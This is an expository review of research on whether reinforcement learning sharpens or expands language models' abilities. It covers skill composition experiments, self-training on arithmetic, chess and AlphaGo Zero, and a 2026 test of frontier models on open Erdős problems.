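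Absolute Zero also depends on human input, despite its name. The base model learned to program from human code, and people designed the interpreter, the three kinds of task and the reward formula. Yang and colleagues distinguish what people provided once from what they must keep providing during training. Absolute Zero needs less continuing human input than DELTA or ProRL, because nobody has to write the next problem or its answer. Yang and colleagues also warn of curriculum collapse, in which the problems a model sets itself stop being varied or useful. The proposer's reward in Absolute Zero discourages tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it gives the same reward to another variation on a familiar puzzle as to a new puzzle of equal difficulty. Only an instruction in the prompt to write something different from a few earlier examples encourages variety.

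## Learning to combine skills the model had only separately

Composition, which means solving a problem by chaining skills learned separately, is the hardest case for both views. The base model can already perform every step, which fits the sharpening view, but it may almost never write the steps one after another, so the whole solution can still be new. Supporters of the sharpening view must then count a solution as available even when no feasible amount of sampling would produce it, and supporters of the expansion view must count it as new even though the model already had every part.

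### Five steps and four links

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It gets all five right with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. It must also carry each result into the next step, so it has to make four links. The table compares a model that follows the whole chain in 1% of its attempts with one that makes each link separately with probability 0.1, then shows two ways of improving the second model.

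| Model | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | 16,384 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the whole chain in 1% of attempts | 0.59% | 78% | over 99.9% |
| Makes each link with probability 0.1 | 0.006% | 1.5% | 62% |
| The same, after practice raises each step to 0.99 | 0.01% | 2.4% | 79% |
| The same, after practice raises each link to 0.9 | 39% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training the first model to chain its steps every time would be sharpening, because it already solved the problem in most sets of 256 attempts. Raising the probability of each link to 0.9 takes the second model from almost never solving the problem to solving it in 39% of single attempts, even though its steps are no better. Practising the steps alone barely helps. The gain from better linking counts as expansion at 256 samples but probably not at 16,384.

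As in the earlier six-step example, training would have to start on easier problems. For the second model, a group of 8 rollouts has a 0.05% chance of containing a success on the five-step problem, compared with 49% on a two-step problem, which needs only one link. Whether practice on two-step problems helps with five-step problems depends on whether linking steps is a general skill or one the model must learn again for each new pair.

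### String functions with hidden definitions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could teach individual skills separately from how to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. A problem of depth one uses a single function, while a problem of depth two applies one function to the output of another. For example, reversing "abc" and then doubling every letter gives "ccbbaa".

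The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model only on its own correct answers, as STaR does. The model could see each function's code while it wrote these answers. The researchers then deleted the code from the prompts, much as Zelikman and colleagues deleted their hints, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 examples. Without the code, the model had to remember what each function name meant to answer correctly.

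In the second stage, they divided the functions into two sets, trained the model on problems from one set and tested it on the other. The test problems therefore combined functions that the model had never practised combining. The model saw only the function names, and the reward depended only on the final string.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy at depth 2 | Accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|
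| RLVR on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| RLVR on depth 2 | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on depth 2 | 15% | at most 2.6% |

RLVR on single functions raised accuracy at depth one to about 90% but did little to improve accuracy on combinations. RLVR on combinations of two functions also helped on problems deeper than any in training, raising accuracy at depth four from 1% to about 15%. Each extra function still cut accuracy roughly in half, so the model had learned to chain functions, but not reliably.

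Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the answers to depth-three problems by type of error. The starting model, the model trained on single functions and the rejection-fine-tuned model all failed in similar ways. They ignored the composition in more than half of their answers, for example by applying one function and stopping, and misread how the functions fitted together in more than 35%. After RLVR on depth-two problems, the model never ignored the composition and got 28.1% of its answers right. Most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function.

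However, RLVR may partly have restored a tendency to chain functions that the first stage of training suppressed. Llama had presumably been trained on plenty of nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples in which applying one function finished the problem, which could have taught it to stop early.

### A gap that widens with more attempts

Yuan and colleagues also compared pass@k before and after the second stage, using 256 problems at each depth and up to 1,024 attempts. At depths one and two, the gap narrowed as k grew, as it does on mathematics benchmarks. At depth five it widened from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They argue that earlier studies found no new skills because those studies tested models on problems the base model could already solve, so the models had little need to learn new skills.

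A gap that widens across the whole range an experiment covers can still close beyond it. In the five-step example, the gap between the second model and its improved version is 39 points at one attempt, more than 98 at 256 attempts, and 38 at 16,384.

Their explanation of the earlier studies is also incomplete. It fits tests such as MATH-500, where the base model solves nearly every question, but ProRL learned to solve few of the hundreds of questions its starting model had failed. The rest may have required skills that the starting model lacked even separately.

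The last experiment tested whether practice at combining string functions helps with a different task, the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. RLVR on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RLVR that included depth-two string problems raised it to 35%. Neither run included Countdown puzzles. A model that had the string training but not the basic Countdown skills failed completely. Part of what RLVR taught therefore seems to transfer to other tasks, but it helped only when the model already had the basic skills for the new task. With four numbers, the best model still solved only about 6%.

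### Why learning only from successes fell short

The rejection fine-tuning in the second stage was also repeated self-training, so its failure shows that the method matters even when the problems and verifier are the same.

Rejection fine-tuning may reinforce mistakes that happen to give correct answers. One of the 25 functions removes adjacent repeated letters, so it leaves a string such as "tihes" unchanged. A model that skips this function on such a string still gets the right answer, and rejection fine-tuning trains on the skipped step as a good example. RLVR rewards the same answer, but it also lowers the probability of skipping the function on strings where that gives a wrong result. This is only a conjecture about the string task, but it is consistent with a separate experiment.

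In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a Transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew its training data and could check every step it wrote. After RLVR with a right-or-wrong reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more samples. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early and then levelled off. It also wrote many invalid shortcuts, whereas the RLVR-trained model concentrated on valid, reusable steps.

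RLVR first made the individual rewriting steps more reliable. The model then began to merge them, replacing several consecutive steps with one larger step or doing independent steps at the same time. These compressed steps were valid, and the model reused them on other problems. They appeared only if pretraining had organised the individual steps into procedures that RLVR could compress.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify Boolean circuits. After GRPO, the model could reach valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that its starting version rarely produced in 1,024. Some of the compressed steps also carried over to a type of problem that training had never required. Training thus expanded what the model could produce within 1,024 attempts, using skills the starting model already had.

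### Skills practised only apart

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less combining of skills in competition-style mathematics. They wrote programs that generate problems from 40 templates, each requiring one kind of reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems that each needed one of two skills, then tested it on problems that needed both.

Training often greatly improved the individual skills. In one pairing, accuracy on problems about rotated polygons rose by nearly 70 points from 13%. On problems that combined both skills, most of the five pairings improved little or not at all, with typical gains of about 6 points. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to combine two skills when they are closely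 aligned and training reinforces both.

This agrees with the string experiment, in which RLVR on single functions also failed to teach composition. Yuan and colleagues make the same comparison and attribute OMEGA's result to training that never rewarded the model for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks carried over to the single skills, but that training on single skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. It recommends that developers favour problems with several verifiable steps over drills in isolated skills.

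OMEGA also combines skills in ways that are harder than a chain, in which the result of one skill is the input to the next. One test problem is to find the greatest common divisor of the polynomials x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The matching training problems are to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the real roots of a polynomial. The answer to the test problem is x² + 1, which has no real roots, so comparing the real roots of the two polynomials does not reveal it. The model has to apply to polynomials the repeated division it uses on whole numbers.

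OMEGA also tested problems that need a different method from the one practised in training. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a model can solve by listing cases. The test problem asks how many words of length n can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Listing cases no longer works, but of the 3^n possible words, only the three that repeat one letter n times need more copies than are available, so the answer is 3^n − 3.

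Accuracy on problems that needed a new method stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. The only notable gain, of 10 points, came from easy variants that the old method could still solve. On a matrix-rank task, training cut accuracy on the problems that needed a new method from 70% to 40%. Practising one method therefore did not lead the model to adopt another, although these accuracies are based on single answers and do not show whether the model could have found the new method with many attempts.

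### Whether examples of composition must come first

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model knew before reinforcement learning began. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which only the remainder after division by 11 counts, and replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols. In an "evaluation" problem, the model is given a starting value and a list of operations and must find the result. In an "inversion" problem, it is given the result and must find the starting value.

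They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 worked solutions to problems with 2 to 5 operations. Forward solutions apply the operations in order, and backward solutions undo them from the end. Some models were trained only on forward solutions, some only on backward solutions, and others on both. They then trained each model with GRPO on problems with 6 to 9 operations. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

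| Worked solutions | Evaluation problems | Inversion problems |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that knew both methods learned to use the right one for each type of problem, which the researchers call strategy selection. This was the main source of improvement. GRPO also made a known method work on longer problems, as the backward model's results on inversion show. But GRPO never taught a model the method it lacked. Models without a suitable method did little better than random guessing, which is right one time in 11, or 9%. Lucky guesses also made the reward misleading, since at least one of 8 random guesses is correct 53% of the time.

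To test composition, Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several of these problems so that each answer fed into the next. One version of the model had seen two-part chains among its worked solutions, and the other had seen only single problems. They then trained both with GRPO on chains of 3 to 5 parts. The first version improved substantially, but the second did not improve at all. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend composition but does not teach it from scratch, and note that this is in tension with the string results.

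The difference may come from the depth of the practice problems. Yuan and colleagues started at depth two, where the model already succeeded some of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started at three parts. A model that rarely makes a link would almost never complete a chain that long, so nearly all of its rewards would come from lucky guesses. They did not test two-part chains, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of missing examples from the effect of starting too deep.

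Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Compositional Self-Improvement* that the examples do not have to come from people. They had a model solve the parts of a hard problem, then combined its answers with a fixed rule to make a training label for the whole problem. Briefly fine-tuning the model on these labels helped reinforcement learning get started on tasks where direct exploration rarely succeeded. This fits the explanation based on depth, because the model already had the individual skills and mainly needed enough early successes to learn from.

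The joining rule brings in outside information and also limits what the model can learn. Shin and colleagues made long additions by putting short ones side by side, so that 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 become 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The rule fails when a block produces a carry. From 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, it gives 1160 + 2245 = 33105, but the correct sum is 3405. Training on these wrong labels broke down after some early gains. When they were filtered out, a small model that had started on additions of 3 to 7 digits reached additions of up to 23 digits over eight rounds of self-training. It also solved additions with a carry between blocks, which the filter had removed from its training.

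The model did not generalise as well when the missing cases required a new kind of answer. In another task, it had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. If two strings are joined and a run crosses the join, the rule for combining their answers gives too small a number, because it compares only the runs inside each string. Accuracy on such runs fell towards zero when they were three symbols longer than any run in either part. Starting skill made a large difference in a third task, finding a route through connected rooms. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms at the start averaged 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms after training, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%.

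### New shapes of solution

Composition can mean adding more steps of the same kind or producing solutions with a new structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two using the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They sorted expressions by pattern, so 9/3 + 1 and 8/2 + 5 both count as A/B + C. They also balanced the training puzzles across patterns, because the usual way of generating puzzles produces mostly simple sums.

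One study trained Qwen2.5 models directly with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers. Within 32 attempts, the 1.5B model solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles and about 40% of six-number puzzles, neither of which was part of training. The model soon produced most five-number patterns at least once, but it took much longer to use them reliably.

To test whether the model could learn new structures, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C and every four-number pattern that extends it from the training puzzles. The 1.5B model still learned to use these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with a budget 512 times that of training. It lacked the ability to tell when the pattern would work. The removed patterns were still similar to ones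 the model practised, since its training included division and adding a third number to other results.

Some structures remained hard regardless of length. The only way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is 8/(3 − 8/3), where the model has to write the first division before working out the expression in brackets. On four-number expressions with a division at the top level, the 1.5B model was correct 88% of the time when dividing one pair of numbers by another, 77% when dividing a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when dividing a single number by a three-number expression. Park and colleagues call this a lookahead bottleneck. Links therefore differ in difficulty, whereas the five-step example gives them all the same probability.

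*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also goes beyond simple chains of functions. It takes 24 of the string functions from Yuan and colleagues and adds 10 ways of routing results between them, such as passing the outputs of two functions to a third. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy across different depths. According to the paper, fine-tuning supplies the basic materials, and reinforcement learning breaks them down into reusable parts.

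*Composition-RL* (2026) moves from artificial tasks to ordinary verifiable problems, linking two so that the second needs the answer to the first. A 4B model trained on these pairs solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RLVR on unlinked problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. The baseline models already solved at least 40% of the chains, so they were far from the edge of their accessible support. The gains are therefore evidence that practice makes chaining more reliable, but not that it makes new problems solvable.

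### What differed between the experiments

The disagreements become smaller when the experiments are arranged by what the model started with and what it practised.

| Task | Source of the single skills | Practised with reinforcement learning | Effect on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| String functions | Fine-tuning on single functions | Single functions | Near zero at depth 3 |
| String functions | Fine-tuning on single functions | Depth 2 | 27% at depth 3 |
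| Pairs of mathematical skills | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | Each skill separately | Little or no gain in most pairings |
| Symbol arithmetic | Fine-tuning on single problems | Chains of 3 to 5 parts | No gain |
| Symbol arithmetic | The same, plus two-part examples | Chains of 3 to 5 parts | Substantial gain |
| Countdown | Pretraining | Three and four numbers | Five numbers and unseen patterns |

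Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to combine skills when the model already solved some combined problems during training, either because the problems were short enough or because it had seen examples. It mostly failed when the model practised skills separately or started with chains it could not complete. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since a 1.5B model learned new Countdown patterns but could not learn symbol chains without examples.

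DELTA's simulation problems are an exception, because practice on separate skills did carry over to combinations there. Program code may make skills easier to merge, but OMEGA and DELTA also differ in their problems and training, so no comparison isolates the effect of code. It is also unclear how much examples help. Two-part worked solutions were enough to start composition in symbol arithmetic, while rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems taught Yuan and colleagues' model almost nothing. The quality of the examples may explain the difference, since the worked solutions were systematic, while the fine-tuning used the model's own answers, checked only by their final string.

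Problems that require merging two methods are the least understood. In a chain, the output of one step always becomes the input of the next, so a model can practise chaining on any pair of steps. But learning to merge methods by applying whole-number division to polynomials teaches a model little about, for example, counting patterns inside a polygon. The models in OMEGA were trained only on separate skills, so it remains open whether practice on some merged problems would help with others.

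## Experiments in arithmetic, chess and Go where the starting data are known

Nobody can list everything in a large language model's training text, so a solution that looks new may closely resemble something in it. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on examples they generated or selected themselves. For Go, DeepMind started with no examples at all.

### Adding longer and longer numbers

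Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter transformer from scratch on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. They wrote the digits in reverse, units first, which is the order people use on paper. Such a model usually fails on much longer numbers, but it can often manage one more digit than it has seen. The training loop exploits that small margin:

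1. The researchers generate 50,000 sums one digit longer than any so far.
2. The model answers them, and its answers become the labels. Nobody corrects them.
3. The model trains for another 1,500 steps on the original sums and all the self-labelled ones, with half of the examples drawn from the newest batch.
4. The next round adds another digit.

The final model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues mainly tested single greedy answers, so they did not measure how many samples the first model would have needed. Even if it had got each digit right 80% of the time, it would have completed a 100-digit sum correctly only about once in five billion attempts, so the final model's ability counts as expansion under the definition used here.

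The short sums already determine the rule for adding and carrying, so self-training extended a known method to longer sums and did not have to discover one. People also supplied the problems and knew that the next ones should be one digit longer.

Harder tasks needed a filter.

| Task | Longest correct examples supplied | Filter | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
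| Copying a string | 10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 75 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | Length and vote | 9 by 9 digits |
| Shortest path in a maze | 9 steps | Vote | 30 steps |

The length filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch, because wrong answers to unfamiliar problems are usually too short. In ordinary addition, accuracy collapsed within a few rounds without the filter, but with it accuracy was still above 98% at 70 digits after 60 rounds.

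The vote used five models trained from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On products of a 5-digit and a 6-digit number, the models averaged 31% accuracy, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. If five models each had an independent 31% chance of being right, four or more would agree on the correct answer only 3.5% of the time. They would agree on the same wrong answer far less often, because there are so many possible wrong answers. The vote therefore discards most of the data. It can't remove errors that the models share, which account for the 6.7% of accepted answers that were wrong.

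### How errors build up

When the filter is weak, the model trains on its mistakes from the previous round and makes new ones. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. If each round kept 98% of the previous round's accuracy, accuracy would fall to 30% after 60 rounds. Without a filter, the model got only 13.7% of 6-by-6 multiplication problems right after seven rounds.

They also planted errors in the training data for reversed addition to see how many the self-training loop could tolerate. Performance held up to a threshold and then collapsed, and the threshold was higher at round 20 than at round 5. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as a dropped digit near the end, did more damage than random numbers of the right length, possibly because random answers teach no consistent rule. The model did not correct its old mistakes, and its accuracy on the examples it had mislabelled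 fell over successive rounds.

In the maze task, the researchers compared the vote with a perfect verifier, and the vote did about as well. Checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path ended in the right place. But mazes and sums have one correct answer that several models can reach independently, and the vote would be less dependable where models tend to make the same mistake.

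*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied self-training without an outside check to Google's Gemma 3 models, using logic puzzles about two or three people, and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by 31.2% in relative terms. The paper puts the minimum starting accuracy for self-training to work on this task at about 30%, although it tested too few model sizes to locate the threshold precisely.

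Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, derive a threshold for loops that do have a verifier. A better model passes more answers, which gives the next round more training data. Leaving out small terms, they guarantee with high probability that a model with accuracy x will reach at least

1 − K/√x

after the next round, where K shrinks as the number of questions grows. With K = 0.2, a model that starts at 10% is guaranteed 37% after one round, 67% after two and 76% after three, and the guarantee levels off at about 77%. Below a starting accuracy of about 4%, the formula guarantees no improvement. Four times as many questions would halve K, which lowers the threshold to about 1% and raises the plateau to 89%. The theory also assumes that only a small share of questions are much harder for the model than the average,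 so it leaves out the problems that matter most to the dispute about expansion.

Liu and colleagues prove that moving from easy to hard problems gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture when neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty. *Teaching by Failure* (2025) uses a verifier to find the problems the model currently gets wrong and trains on those next, which avoids having to rank the problems by hand.

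### Chess models that beat the players they imitate

A model can exceed the people it learned from without any self-training. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the next character in records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data did not include the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. On this kind of rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four.

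The researchers then rated the models in games against weak settings of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always writes its most probable next character, the first two models were rated about 1500. The third did not play better than the players in its data.

Zhang and colleagues prove when a model trained to imitate a group of players can beat the best of them. A perfect imitator chooses each move with the average of the players' probabilities, so its expected result is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor the most popular move, as in a majority vote. The model can beat the best player at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most popular move.

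Suppose each player finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many blunders, none more than 10% of the time. The best move is then the most popular, and a model sampled at low temperature plays it every time. But if half of the players fall into the same trap, the model always does too.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. This is sharpening, because it strengthens the model's existing ranking of moves and adds no information about which moves are good. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions, presumably the ones where players blunder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random errors. They say the effect is no evidence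 that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish this removal of errors from two other ways a model might surpass its sources, which they call skill selection and skill generalization. The strength of the sources still matters a great deal. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess transformer, also trained only to predict moves, that beat the model trained on players rated up to 1500 by 163 games to 7, with 30 draws. This is a lead of about 363 rating points, although the two models also differ in design. Further training on the games of 14 top players, including Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So, usually made the newer model better at predicting their moves but changed its strength by no more than 40 points, so copying a strong player's choices evidently does not transfer much of the calculation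 behind them.

### AlphaGo, with human games and without

DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move, on 30 million positions from games played on a Go server. It predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. They then had the network play earlier versions of itself, with the result of each game as the only reward. The self-trained network won more than 80% of its games against the imitating one when neither searched ahead through possible moves.

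The complete program added a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, and a search through possible continuations. It beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Within the search, however, the network trained to imitate human players worked better than the self-trained network, which was stronger on its own. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Yue and colleagues later found a similar tradeoff in language models, where those trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt but gained less from many attempts.

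AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started a network with random parameters and gave the program only the rules. Its search runs 1,600 simulations before each move in self-play:

1. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value found for the move so far, and U is a bonus for moves that the network favours or the search has rarely tried.
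2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network estimates the winner and gives probabilities for the next moves.
3. The program adds this estimate to the averages of all the moves on the path.

The bonus is

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. In the self-play games the program chooses among moves according to their visits.

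Suppose there are two moves, A and B, to which the network gives probabilities of 90% and 10%. The search finds that A leads on average to an even game (value 0), while B leads to a 60% chance of winning (value 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1). With c = 1, about 89% of the 1,600 simulations go to B. Training the network to match these shares moves its probability for B towards 89%. If the network learned the shares exactly, the next search would give B about 99% of the simulations. The search reversed the network's ranking because it looked at what follows each move, whereas sharpening the network's probabilities could only have made A more frequent.

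*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the network's choice of moves only if the value estimates are accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero keeps them accurate by training the same network to predict who wins its games, since the rules determine the winner without error. The program also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that it doesn't miss moves the network rates as hopeless.

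After 72 hours of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional moves better than the self-trained one, but the self-trained player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero found many standard human corner sequences by itself and later preferred previously unknown variations.

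Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the program's strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the program is strong. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games and relied on hand-designed inputs, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data. Starting from human games also didn't limit Master to human strength, since it had beaten the strongest professionals 60–0 online.

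AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of expansion in this subject. A Go player makes about 75 moves per game, each chosen from about 250 legal moves. A player choosing at random would produce one particular sequence of 75 good moves about once in 10^180 games, so no feasible number of samples from the starting network would have contained strong play.

Self-play training can transfer much, but not all, of the search's strength to the network. The larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network played its most probable move. The lower rating is close to the 3,144 of the program that beat Fan Hui. Chess networks have since gone further. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a Leela Chess Zero network, trained by the same kind of self-play, that reportedly plays at grandmaster level without any search. *Chessformer*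 (2026) reports early experiments in which models trained on self-play games from two different kinds of network reached almost the same strength. It concludes that the strength of the player with search matters far more than the type of network it uses.

### The language-model recipe applied to chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the usual training stages of a language model to chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on puzzles with written-out reasoning that listed several possible continuations one after another. They then ran GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

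The results look much more like those of language models than like AlphaGo Zero's. Pass@1 rose substantially, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Only the 20-million-parameter model gained much at pass@16. On easy puzzles, training mostly made the fine-tuned model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves the model had almost never played, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

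Chess has few legal moves and an exact check, so neither a huge action space nor a flawed verifier can explain the flat pass@16. The cause may be the lack of search. The models wrote out continuations, but no separate procedure evaluated them and gave the model better moves to learn from. The runs were also far shorter than AlphaGo Zero's and used a fixed set of 156,000 puzzles, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of search was the cause.

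### How language models differ

| Setting | Choices at each step | Check | Search that improves the policy | Graded difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' arithmetic | A few characters | None, or agreement between models | None | One more digit per round |
| Zhang and colleagues' chess | 32 characters | None | None | None |
| AlphaGo Zero | At most 362 moves | The rules of Go | Tree search before every move | An opponent of equal strength |
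| Language models with RLVR | Tens of thousands of tokens | Answer key, unit tests or proof checker | Usually none | Whatever problems developers supply |

AlphaGo Zero's search runs 1,600 simulations per move, enough to try every legal move several times. The same number of simulations can't cover a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and running that many for each token of a 6,000-token answer would take almost ten million. Pretraining on human text narrows the choice to a few plausible tokens, which is one reason language models can't easily do without human data. Shen and colleagues add that a randomly initialized language model would almost never earn a reward.

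Even random self-play in Go earns rewards, because every finished game has a winner. By contrast, a group of rollouts on a hard mathematics problem may all fail, leaving the model nothing to learn from. Evenly matched players also keep the chance of success near one half, where each result is most informative.

The result of a Go game is exactly what the player is trying to achieve. An answer key for a mathematics problem checks only the final answer, so it passes some faulty arguments, as Wen and colleagues found. A formal proof checker is closest to the rules of Go because it examines every step. But for an unfinished proof, it can confirm only that the steps so far are valid. It doesn't estimate whether they will lead to a complete proof, as AlphaGo Zero's value estimates do for winning a game. Without a dependable estimate of that kind, a language model learns only from complete solutions,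 whereas a tree search can combine parts of many simulations into a good line of play.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes AlphaGo Zero as a system that improves its own training input. The difficulty of that input rises along with the quality of the moves, because the opponent gets stronger whenever the player does. Lee and colleagues could instead measure difficulty in arithmetic by the number of digits, but they note that nobody has a comparable measure for mathematics in general. Their fastest schedule reached 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41, but it used test scores to choose the next problems.

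## New mathematical and scientific results from frontier systems

Researchers can run controlled experiments only on models small enough for them to train. The largest models belong to a few companies, and during 2026 these models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Open problems are useful tests because the training text can't contain a published solution. A correct proof is therefore new to people, but nobody outside the companies can sample the base models to find out whether they could already produce it.

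### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Most announcements of new results come from the company that trained the model and give few details about how the model got them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more open test. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a catalogue of them. Bloom chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

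Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, gave each model one attempt at each of 68 problems, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours. The models could run code, check their proofs and delegate work to subagents. They had no internet access but could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved none, nor did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

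Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Astra solved five problems at least once. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
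| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300 and so would have fit within the original budget. The four other models failed on both problems. If each had a 50% chance of solving each problem, the probability of all eight attempts failing would be 1 in 256, so Astra was almost certainly better at these problems than the others as a group.

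Astra's failures are less informative because it made only 172 unsuccessful attempts at the other 63 problems, fewer than three per problem. Even three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, including at least 12 on which Astra had failed every time. If Astra made the average number of attempts at those 12, its average success rate on them was probably below about 9%. A model with a 9% success rate on a problem has a 61% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so Astra may have been able to solve some of the 12 with more attempts.

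Requiring proofs in Lean also lowers scores. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about unit distances with an 18-page argument. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the written proof could cite.

### A release of 722 manuscripts

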